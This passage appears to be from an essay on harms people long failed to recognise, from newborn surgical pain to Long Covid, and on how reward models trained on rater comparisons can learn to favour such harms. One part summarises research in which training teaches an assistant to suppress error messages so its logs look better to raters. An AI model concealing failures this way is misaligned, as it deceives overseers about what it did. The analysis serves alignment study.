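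Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* records that Anand, then a young doctor in Oxford, first studied infants' hormonal responses to the stress of surgery and only later looked into where the idea that babies feel no pain had come from. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987) reports his best-known experiment, on sixteen premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide and curare, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid.

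The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of adrenaline and other stress hormones, and their blood sugar rose more. They broke down more protein for days afterwards, and had complications with their circulation and metabolism that the fentanyl group did not. The trial was small, with sixteen babies, and its suitably cautious conclusion was that preventing the stress response "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome". But later trials had similar results. Halothane, an anaesthetic gas, also reduced the response in full-term babies.

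The review addressed the theoretical arguments. Adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with thin myelin or none, and although a baby's signals travel more slowly, they have a shorter distance to cover. In one randomised study of circumcision without anaesthetic, 90% of the circumcised babies showed altered behaviour for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of the others. In a similar study, babies given a local anaesthetic did not show this change.

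None of this proves that a newborn feels pain in the way an adult does. Anand and Hickey say that, strictly, they are writing about nociception, the nervous system's response to injury, and that it matters "regardless of any philosophical view on consciousness". This made the case hard to dismiss, because even a surgeon who believed that babies felt nothing had to admit that those given fentanyl in the trial had fewer complications. Doctors could therefore decide what to do without first settling what newborns experience.

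Jill Lawson, an American, shares credit with the trial for changing practice. She learned that her premature son had undergone the same heart operation in 1985 while paralysed and without anaesthesia, and she took the story to the newspapers the year before the trial appeared. Pain relief has since become standard for newborn surgery, and in 2007 the Canadian Paediatric Society and its American counterpart issued a joint statement on managing newborn pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain now notes alongside its definition of pain, as quoted in O&G Magazine, that someone who cannot speak may still be in pain and need treatment. But there is still no way to ask infants what they feel, so *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) describes brain recordings as a surrogate from which to infer it.

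### Rape that victims did not call rape

Before the late 1980s, most American figures on rape came from the police or from a government crime survey that did not ask about rape directly. A woman was counted in either only if she regarded what had happened as a crime and volunteered it, so the figures depended partly on victims' own judgment of what had been done to them.

The psychologist Mary Koss and her colleagues Christine Gidycz and Nadine Wisniewski surveyed 6,159 students at 32 American colleges and universities for *The Scope of Rape* (1987). They asked women about specific experiences, such as having intercourse when they didn't want to because a man had threatened them or held them down, rather than whether anyone had raped them. They then compared the answers with the legal definition. Since the age of fourteen, 15.4% of the women had had an experience that met the definition of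 rape, and another 12.1% had had one that met the definition of attempted rape. Koss's group calculated that their rate for recent rapes was ten to fifteen times the crime survey's. The men's answers provided some confirmation, since 4.4% of them described having done things that counted as rape.

Only 27% of the women whose experience met the definition of rape thought of themselves as rape victims. Later studies found the same pattern. Laura Wilson and Katherine Miller (2016) combined 28 of them, covering 5,917 women, and estimated that about 60% of women who had been raped did not call it rape.

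These women all knew the word "rape." Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, discusses an explanation by the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, who distinguishes the official definition of rape from the working definition people apply. The working definition often includes myths, such as that a husband cannot rape his wife, so a woman who relies on it may conclude that what happened to her was something else. As in Falbo's golden boy case, a distorting picture misleads onlookers, but here it also misleads the person who was harmed.

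The social work scholar Neil Gilbert objected that Koss was overruling the women's own account of their lives. He also objected to a question about unwanted intercourse "because a man gave you alcohol or drugs", which could have counted encounters that a woman merely regretted. The second complaint was fair, though it does not affect the answers about force. In 2007 Koss and others published a revised questionnaire that described incapacity much more precisely.

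The first complaint is more serious because it applies the case for deferring to raters to people with first-hand knowledge. But women could reject the word "rape" without denying that they had been harmed. When Koss's group asked the women what they called the experience, about half chose "miscommunication" and some called it a crime other than rape. Only about one in ten said they did not feel victimised. Most disagreed about what kind of harm it was, and Koss's method let researchers record the event without first settling that disagreement.

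Bartlett argues that experts lack some of the relevant concepts, because a victim understands the fear, shame or betrayal involved in a way that a lawyer or social worker does not. Official definitions aim to be objective and tend to leave these out. A survey that uses such a definition to ask about acts can count rapes quite well without capturing much of what was bad about them.

The crime survey also changed in the early 1990s, when a redesign added explicit questions about rape and other sexual attacks. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared the two versions and found that the new one picked up 157% more rapes, a difference due to the questions rather than to any change in the country.

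### Long Covid

At the start of 2020, Long Covid was not yet a recognized condition. Public health agencies classed patients by how badly they needed hospital care, and a World Health Organization mission to China reported in February that mild cases typically recovered in about two weeks. People who stayed at home and did not get better fitted none of the categories. Many had been unable to get a test, so they were not officially counted as having had the disease.

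Patients found each other online. On 20 May 2020 Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid, and others quickly took it up. That month a group of patients also published a survey of 640 people with lasting symptoms, only about a quarter of whom had tested positive. A researcher who required a positive test, which is ordinarily good practice, would have excluded most of the evidence.

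Felicity Callard and Perego, in *How and Why Patients Made Long Covid* (2021), describe how the term moved from patients to journalists, doctors and governments. This happened much faster than in the other cases. The World Health Organization had a diagnostic code for the condition by September 2020 and a clinical definition by October 2021. England's health service announced specialist clinics within five months of the hashtag.

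Patients could show that lasting illness existed, but not how common it was. A larger patient-led survey in 2021 covered 3,762 people from 56 countries and listed 203 symptoms, but it recruited largely through support groups and had no comparison group. It needed one because people who have never had Covid also get tired and have headaches. Aranka Ballering and colleagues (2022) could make the comparison because a Dutch project had been sending the same questionnaires to tens of thousands of people throughout the pandemic. Three to five months after infection, 21.4% had at least one important symptom that had clearly worsened, compared with 8.7% of similar people who had not had Covid. The difference suggests that infection was responsible in about one in eight people who had Covid, so the patients were right about the illness, though some of the symptoms they attributed to it would have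 happened anyway.

### What ended each gap

In each of these cases, somebody introduced a kind of evidence that did not depend on the people already judging having a concept of the harm. Those people did not change their minds simply by looking harder.

| What ended the gap | Why it worked | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A physical trace (child abuse) | A fracture shows on an X-ray whatever the parents say | The same trace can have several explanations, and doctors preferred an infection for decades |
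| A controlled trial (newborn pain) | The damage shrank when doctors treated the suspected cause | It measures a stand-in for the harm, and somebody must suspect the harm before running it |
| Questions about acts (rape) | Victims could report what happened without accepting a label | The wording decides what counts |
| Sufferers comparing notes (Long Covid) | A pattern appeared that no single clinic could see | People with similar stories attract each other and may shape each other's accounts |

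The evidence often existed long before anyone understood it. Rosenberg's notes from the orphanage record the facial bruises that a modern doctor would look for first. Any anaesthetist could have read babies' heart rates during surgery. Anyone who keeps good records, including developers who store a model's answers, can search them again once they know what to look for.

Each method suited the problem it solved. Newborns could not compare experiences, and an X-ray cannot show whether a woman consented. A trial could not have discovered Long Covid in May 2020 because no one yet knew what to measure. Recognizing child abuse required both physical evidence and an explanation of the parents' silence. Caffey had the evidence in 1946, but doctors did not act on it until the explanation persuaded them to sixteen years later.

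The phrase "missing concept" also fits some cases better than others. It fits Long Covid best, because the harm was new. For child abuse, a few people had the concept, while most of their colleagues were using a wrong one. Surgeons had the concept of pain but did not apply it to one group of patients, partly because of a mistaken theory about nerves and partly because they feared the drugs. Better information was enough to correct the theory. Little of this history matches the popular story in which a new word suddenly makes everyone see the harm.

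### Concepts that were false or stretched

New concepts of harm can also be wrong. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, claimed to have identified a disease that made enslaved people run away. He called it drapetomania and recommended whipping to prevent it. The diagnosis had a Greek name, a list of signs and a treatment, and it appeared in a medical journal. It also made the harm of slavery harder to see, because a doctor who regards escape as a symptom has no reason to ask what the patient is escaping from.

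The satanic abuse panic is more troubling because the people behind it had mostly learned the right lesson from Kempe. By the 1980s they knew that adults had ignored child abuse, and they were determined not to ignore it again. In 1983 a mother accused a teacher at the McMartin preschool in California of molesting her son. Interviewers questioned hundreds of children, some of whom eventually described secret tunnels and animal sacrifice. The trials ended in 1990 without a conviction. In Britain the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine (1994) examined 84 alleged cases of ritual abuse for the government. She found evidence of ritual in three, and none of those was satanic.

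Sena Garven and colleagues (1998) tested the interviewing methods used in the McMartin investigation. A visitor came to a nursery and told the children a story. A week later, interviewers asked the children whether he had done things that he had not, such as tearing a book. With suggestive questions alone, the children agreed 17% of the time. When interviewers also used techniques from the McMartin transcripts, such as praising accusations and telling each child what others had already said, they agreed 58% of the time. Most of the agreement among the McMartin children had probably come from the interviewers, even though many children seemed to be reporting the same thing independently.

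A concept can also fit its central cases but be wrongly applied to others. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice have expanded in recent decades. They have come to cover milder cases as well as new kinds of case, as when "abuse" came to include emotional abuse and neglect. Haslam does not claim that this is always a mistake. An expanded concept may include real suffering that the old one left out, but it may also lead people to treat ordinary unhappiness as an injury, or to punish small offences as if they were large ones.

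The child protection figures show how hard it can be to tell which has happened. Neglect accounts for most confirmed cases, though Kempe's group began with broken bones. Including neglect seems right, even if it could look like creep, because neglect can kill a child and the agencies' purpose is to protect children. Extending the word to parents who let a ten-year-old walk to school alone would be different. That child has little in common with Kempe's patients, and an investigation might do more harm than the walk.

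Doctors and lawyers still argue over shaken baby syndrome, a diagnosis that grew out of Caffey's discovery and is now called abusive head trauma. It relies heavily on bleeding around the brain and in the retina. Berthold and colleagues describe a broad international consensus supporting the diagnosis, including a 2018 statement by many medical societies, and they criticise the philosopher Nicholas Binney for concluding that its foundations are weak. In their view, he ignored the early European literature and confused scientific standards with legal ones. But a Swedish government agency that reviewed the research in 2016 found too little good evidence to say how accurately the classic signs identify shaking. One difficulty is circularity, because if doctors use the signs to decide which children are victims, a study of those victims will find the signs.

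Both sides could be partly right. Violence does cause these injuries, as Tardieu knew, but it does not follow that the injuries alone prove violence in a particular case. A concept that helped doctors recognise abuse could also lead some of them to diagnose it when it has not occurred.

### Telling a good concept from a bad one

One possible test is who proposed the concept. The women in Ithaca and the Long Covid patients had little power, while Cartwright spoke for slaveholders. If powerful people shape shared concepts to suit themselves, perhaps concepts from excluded groups deserve to be believed.

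*Hermeneutical injustice: blood-sports and the English Defence League* (Romdenh-Romluc, 2016) describes two groups that seem to be victims of hermeneutical injustice on Fricker's definition, though that conclusion is hard to accept. The first is British men who take part in badger-baiting and dog-fighting. They are typically working class, with few routes into journalism, law or politics. They cannot get others to see their sport as a legitimate tradition, and they risk prison as a result. The second is the English Defence League, an anti-Muslim street movement that recruited mainly from similar men. It described itself as a human rights organisation but could not get the public to agree.

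Romdenh-Romluc argues that Fricker relies on two separate ideas: that it is wrong for powerful groups to impose their concepts on weaker ones, and that some concepts deserve a place in the shared stock while others do not. The two ideas usually lead to the same conclusion, but in these examples they don't. Romdenh-Romluc also admits to being in an uncomfortable position, since an academic who decides that the League's concepts do not deserve a place is using exactly the kind of power that is wrong according to the first idea.

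So we can infer from a concept's origin how likely it is that others have ignored it unfairly, but not whether the concept is any good. It seems better to judge that by what happens once people start using it.

A good concept can turn out not to apply. Virchow's infection theory was wrong but respectable, because it predicted an infection that thousands of autopsies could fail to find. The only possible evidence against drapetomania was an enslaved person who was happy to stay, and Cartwright's theory would have called that person healthy. Some investigators of satanic abuse took a child's denial as a sign of how frightened the child was. Kempe's concept comes uncomfortably close to this, because it treats a parent's denial as compatible with guilt and sometimes as a clue to it. But his concept can still be tested, because an X-ray shows a fracture whether or not the parent is lying.

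The evidence should also come from people who have not influenced one another. The students Koss surveyed did not hear each other's answers, and men and women separately described the same kinds of acts. The McMartin children, however, heard about each other's accusations from their questioners. Long Covid falls between the two. Patients certainly talked to each other, so the Dutch data were valuable because they came from people who had not joined a study of Long Covid.

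We can also ask whether acting on the concept helps the people it is supposed to describe. Fentanyl left babies with fewer complications, while the treatment for drapetomania benefited only the owner. When the people concerned can speak, they should have a large say in what counts as a benefit, and Bartlett warns that experts who impose their own concept on victims may commit another injustice. Newborns cannot speak, so Anand had to judge benefit by outcomes that almost anyone would want for a baby.

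These tests take time, and most are of little use when someone first proposes a name. In May 2020, a doctor hearing about Long Covid had only a hashtag and a patient survey to go on, with no comparison group. The right response was to investigate the claim without yet assuming it was true. Doctors who waited for proof failed their patients, but the adults who acted without it in 1983 also did a great deal of damage.

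### The objection from hindsight

One could object that these cases prove very little because of how they were chosen. Child abuse and newborn pain are famous because the new concept was accepted, and a list of successful concepts will always suggest that the doubters were blind. Adding drapetomania and the satanic panic helps only slightly, since those failures were also chosen from famous cases. The list still leaves out the many obscure harms that someone proposed and everyone else ignored, often correctly.

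This objection is right about frequency, because we cannot infer from four cases how often a harm goes unrecognised or how likely the next proposed harm is to be real. To estimate either, a researcher would need something like a record of every new harm that doctors proposed in a given decade and what became of each. The fact that people missed child abuse does not show that they are probably missing whatever harm someone is worried about now.

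Hindsight also makes the earlier judges look worse than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't. Doehle's theory of the coughing baby, which sounds absurd today, followed from the leading theory of 1890, and the baby had in fact been ill. Anaesthetists who gave newborns very little anaesthetic were also trying not to kill them with drugs whose effects were hard to control.

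The cases still refute the general claim that there is no harm if competent, well-meaning judges agree there is none, because one clear counterexample is enough. The evidence for these harms also does not come only from looking back. Lesser wrote about cruel parents seventy years before Kempe. Anand's trial assigned babies at random and measured what happened next, so its result does not depend on hindsight.

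Long Covid comes closest to a fair test because patients made their claim before anyone knew whether it was true. In May 2020, they said that a supposedly short illness was lasting for months. Other people then collected data that could have proved them wrong, but it showed that they were largely right. Someone could run a similar test deliberately by listing harms that people are proposing now, writing down what evidence should appear if each is real, and checking in ten years. The list would include proposed harms that turn out not to be real, which histories like these mostly leave out.

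## What a reward model learns about a harm that few raters recognise

Most people missed the harms in the last section, but a few recognised them. Tardieu, for example, recognised beaten children a century before most doctors did. A pool of raters is likely to be similar, with a few who recognise a given harm and many who don't. We can use two standard formulas to calculate what a reward model learns from such a pool. The result depends surprisingly little on how bad the harm is, and a great deal on whether the harmful feature also pleases people.

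### From choices to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score, and that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often the further ahead it is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer that is ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by 3 wins 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

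Training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a harm present in both cancels out. If both replies to the user with the forgotten birthday call her sister a narcissist, a rater who objects still has to pick one of them, and the reward model learns nothing about such judgments.

Training then raises the reward, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for a model that balances the two exactly:

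$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is a possible answer, and $r(x,y)$ is that answer's reward. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives the answer, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability after training. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how heavily training penalises drift from the reference model, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward change behaviour a lot. (Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) A model's policy is its rule for choosing answers, and $\pi^*$ is called a tilted policy because it is the reference policy tilted towards high rewards. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$.

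When we compare two answers to the same message, $Z(x)$ cancels. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$.

### A worked example

Suppose two replies to the birthday message are equally helpful, but one of them adds the verdict on the sister. Every rater gives that reply an extra 0.4 points because the verdict makes it feel loyal. One rater in ten also recognises the verdict as harmful and takes off 3 points. These numbers are invented, though Sharma and colleagues' thumbs-up data suggest that users can like answers of this kind.

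For the nine in ten raters who do not recognise the harm, the harmful reply scores 0.4 higher than the alternative and wins 59.9% of comparisons. For the one in ten who do, it scores 2.6 lower and wins 6.9%. Across all raters, it wins 0.9 × 59.9% + 0.1 × 6.9% = 54.6% of comparisons.

The reward model is trained on the choices without any record of who made them, so it fits them all with one gap between the two replies' scores. The gap that predicts 54.6% is ln(0.546/0.454), or about +0.18, so the harmful reply scores higher even though a tenth of the raters think it much worse. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful reply by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. A model that wrote the two replies equally often before training would then write the harmful one 86% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds rise by only 20%.

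The table varies how much the harmful feature pleases raters and keeps everything else the same.

| Points for the pleasing effect | Harmful reply's wins if 10% recognise the harm | Learned reward | Odds multiplied by ($\beta$ = 0.1) | Share who must recognise the harm before the reward turns negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | −0.18 | about 1/6 | any |
| 0.2 | 50.1% | 0.00 | about 1 | 10% |
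| 0.4 | 54.6% | +0.18 | about 6 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 63.1% | +0.54 | about 210 | 32% |

In the first row, the harmful feature has no appeal of its own, so raters who don't recognise the harm split evenly and the few who do decide the result. If only 1% of raters recognise it, the learned reward is about −0.02, and the odds of the harmful reply fall by 17%. The danger therefore comes from harms that people enjoy, since training will usually discourage a harm that most people find neutral, provided that somebody in the pool objects to it.

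The severity of a harm has little effect on how many raters must object before the reward turns negative, because however strongly a rater objects, all she can do in a comparison is choose the other answer. Suppose the one rater in ten who recognises the harm thought the verdict so terrible that they would never choose it. The harmful reply would still win 53.9% of comparisons and receive a reward of +0.16. The share of raters needed to turn the reward negative would fall only from 18.6% to 16.5%.

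If 15% of raters recognise the harm, the average value that raters place on the verdict is 0.4 − 0.15 × 3, or −0.05, so on average they think it makes the reply slightly worse. Yet the harmful reply wins 51.9% of comparisons and gets a positive reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this kind of discrepancy to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is whether the rater recognises the harm. They show that fitting a model to numerical scores by ordinary regression would recover the average, but fitting it to comparisons generally does not.

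In their own example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students aren't missing a concept and know exactly what they need, but there are too few of them to outweigh the majority. The effect on training is the same whether the majority fails to recognise a harm or is simply not exposed to it.

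With more than two possible answers, the result depends on the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose we add a third reply that earns the same 0.4 points by sympathising with the user without judging her sister. On average, it wins 57% of its comparisons, the harmful reply 50%, and the plain reply 43%. The sympathetic reply now gets the highest reward, because raters who don't recognise the harm have no preference between the sympathetic and harmful replies. But the harmful reply still beats the plain one. Developers can therefore help by including answers that give people what they liked about the harmful answer without the harm, though they have to know which answers those are.

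According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce several raters' judgments of a pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This makes the problem worse. If five raters from the example's pool judge each pair, the harmful reply wins 58.5% of the majority votes. The learned reward rises to +0.34, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds of the harmful reply rise about thirtyfold instead of sixfold.

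### Why more ratings from the same pool do not help

As with the jury theorem, extra votes only make a wrong result more certain. With 100 comparisons, the harmful reply would win fewer than half about 15% of the time by chance, and the reward model would then learn the correct sign. With 10,000 comparisons, this would almost never happen. Raising the share of raters who recognise the harm from 10% to 20% would make the reward slightly negative with the same number of ratings.

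The developer also cannot tell from the win rate that anything is wrong. A pool in which everyone mildly prefers the harmful reply, by 0.18 points, would produce the same 54.6% as a pool in which a tenth of the raters strongly object. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, developers cannot identify the mix of preferences from choices between pairs of answers and need rankings of at least three. A developer who discovered the dissenting tenth would still have to decide whether they were right.

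A close vote may not produce a small gap in reward, though in theory it should. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar gaps for pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the models had been trained on every rater's label. If that holds for the birthday replies, a real reward model could score the harmful one higher by much more than 0.18, as it might if every rater had preferred it.

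### When raters see only part of what happened

The raters in the example have all read the whole of both replies. Models increasingly run commands or read web pages and then report back, so a rater may see only a summary of what they did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference training does in this situation. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the value she expects:

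$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what the model actually did, and $O(s)$ is the part the rater sees. $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability she gives to each behaviour $s'$ the model might have shown, and $G(s')$ is how good that behaviour would really be. They prove that if the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, so it maximises how good behaviour looks, which may differ from how good it is.

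In one of their examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads only the log. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees no message about the second program has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers the log with no message to one with an honest error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

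Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job will reward long, detailed logs, although she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the behaviour more than they otherwise would. They call the second overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. Whenever training favours the behaviour that looks best over the behaviour that is best, at least one of the two must occur. The same problems arise with methods that skip the reward model.

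Lang and colleagues show that the developer may be unable to correct for this even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the rater can only judge the two possibilities together. If she thinks them equally likely and values the log at 5, each could be worth 5, or hiding errors could be worth 10 and not hiding them 0. More comparisons cannot narrow these values down, because every comparison involves the same log.

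This ambiguity isn't always present. In the example of the detailed logs, a developer who knows the rater's beliefs can recover her values exactly from her feedback. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which standard training failed. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, this method failed because of the ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

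In all these examples, the rater has the concept she needs but lacks information. She knows what an error is and doesn't want the assistant to hide one, so showing her the hidden facts would be enough.

### Misjudging a feature and not having it

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model a person's beliefs about features, such as whether a story is scary or a piece of code is simple, instead of their beliefs about everything that happened. This lets us state precisely how a rater who overlooks a harm differs from one who has no concept of it.

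The rater's ontology is the set of features in terms of which she describes and values what a model does. Lang and Forré write this set as $\Omega$. The true value of some behaviour $\xi$, by the rater's own standards, is a weighted sum over her features:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for one feature, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how much of it is really present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much she likes it, which is negative for a harm. Her actual rating uses the same weights but replaces the true amounts with the amounts she believes are present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, after seeing the evidence $o$:

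$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

A rater misjudges a feature when $\epsilon_\omega$ differs from $\lambda_\omega$. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who evaluates computer code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she rates all four as if they had no vulnerabilities, her ratings are compatible with any value of $R$ for vulnerabilities. A developer inferring her values from these ratings could even conclude that she likes vulnerabilities.

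A single extra rating can fix this. Suppose she rates the flawed code at 1 because she sees that it is valid but misses its vulnerability. She then rates another piece of valid code at −2 because she notices a vulnerability in it. If the developer knows what she noticed each time, they can infer that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 3 points and correct her first rating from 1 to −2. This works even if she never finds the vulnerability she missed, as long as she notices one in other code.

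One form of Lang and Forré's method requires that, for every bad feature that can occur, the rater sometimes believes it is present. This is much less demanding than requiring her to judge everything correctly, and it suggests a practical use for easy cases, where the harm is obvious enough for ordinary raters to notice.

Now suppose that the harm is not in $\Omega$. The rater has no feature for letting someone else decide what you think of your sister, so there is no $R(\omega)$ for it. Both her rating and $G$, which is supposed to be the true value, therefore leave it out. A developer could correct all her mistaken beliefs, recover her values perfectly, and still find no penalty for the harm. Easy cases would not help either, because she would see even an obvious example of the harm as a reply with some other set of features.

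Which of these situations a rater is in can depend on how broadly we describe what she cares about. A rater in 1974 who approved of telling a secretary to laugh off her boss's touching may have had no feature for sexual harassment. But she probably cared whether people's jobs made them ill, and Carmita Wood's job had done that. On this broader description, she already had the relevant feature but misjudged how much illness the advice would lead to. A user's sense that a message drafted by a model "wasn't me" may be harder to redescribe, because the loss isn't obviously a case of something she already counted as bad.

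The developer could test this by describing the consequences of an answer in words the rater already uses, without teaching her the new concept. If her rating falls, she had the relevant value and was misjudging the answer. If it doesn't, she may lack the value, or she may not mind the consequences enough to lower her rating.

Lang and Forré also propose using a capable language model to supply the features, since listing every feature a person cares about is not feasible. The developer would use the model's internal representations in place of the rater's ontology. To simulate her beliefs, the developer would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call simulating her beliefs the most speculative part. If the method worked, it could correct for things the rater overlooks. But it aims to recover her own value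 function, so it would also reproduce whatever that function leaves out.

### What happens to things the reward leaves out

A reward can encourage a harm just by ignoring it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which leaving something people value out of a reward is enough to destroy it. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a machine maximises a reward that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so having more of one eventually means having less of another, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

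Their first theorem is that if the machine optimises fully and the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the machine raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1, but the overall value falls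 from 20 to 14.1.

The first theorem does not guarantee a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation can make things arbitrarily bad. For any given level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. When the first condition holds, it does not matter which attributes the designer omits or how the machine optimises.

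Preference training meets these conditions only in part. If an omitted feature occurs independently of everything that affects the reward, tilting the policy leaves that feature's frequency unchanged. An unrecognised harm becomes more common only if it tends to accompany something that raises the reward, as the verdict on the sister accompanies loyalty, or if avoiding it means giving up something that raises the reward, such as brevity or warmth.

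Training also stops well short of full optimisation, because $\beta$ is greater than zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that began by writing both birthday replies equally often still writes the harmless one 14% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05 this falls to about 2.5%, and it approaches zero as $\beta$ does. The theorem describes that limit, but developers choose the value of $\beta$ used in training.

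Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing anything the reward doesn't cover. The penalty on drift is a crude version of this. Its advantage is that nobody needs to name what it protects, but it also preserves bad habits in the reference model. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the reward to include the attributes they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions. But someone has to look at the current state and tell which attributes matter, and a person who lacks the concept of a harm would leave it out of every revision.

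### Whether a penalty can carry over from other harms

The argument so far has left out what the reward model learns before it is trained on ratings. It starts out as a language model, trained on text that describes far more harms than any one rater could name. If raters mark down insults, threats and manipulation, perhaps the reward model will also give lower scores to a related harm that they missed.

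There is good evidence that reward models retain a lot from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One based on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

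They then trained their own reward models from both language models, using identical ratings. The difference narrowed with more data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, did not converge with the other two. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserved more of the original model. So whatever a language model has absorbed about a harm could well survive in the reward model. But it might have absorbed approval as easily as disapproval, and these experiments did not test whether a penalty for one harm spreads to another.

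Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran a closer test in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe requests, then trained another version without any examples of four topics. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe requests a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

| Topic | Score with the topic in training | Score with the topic removed |
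|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier recognised three of the four topics about as well without having seen any examples, which does support the reply. Copyright may be the exception because a request for the text of a novel looks much like an ordinary request, while fraud and violence resemble other things that people label unsafe. Many unrecognised harms are probably more like copyright, such as an answer that takes the user's side against her sister without using any alarming words.

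The experiment also differs from the birthday example because Islam and Surdeanu removed the examples of each topic rather than relabelling them as safe. Raters who fail to recognise a harm still add data about it, because they choose between answers that contain it and answers that do not. If the harm pleases them, their choices are evidence in its favour.

Suppose the reward model carries over a penalty from other examples of manipulation and scores the harmful birthday reply 0.5 points below the other. It then predicts that the harmful reply will win 38% of comparisons, but raters choose it 54.6% of the time. Training on these comparisons reduces the discrepancy by raising the harmful reply's score and, with enough of them, puts it 0.18 points ahead again. Some of the penalty may survive if the reward model cannot distinguish the birthday reply from the manipulation that raters do mark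 down. A more capable reward model would be better at making that distinction, and so better at learning the raters' mistake.

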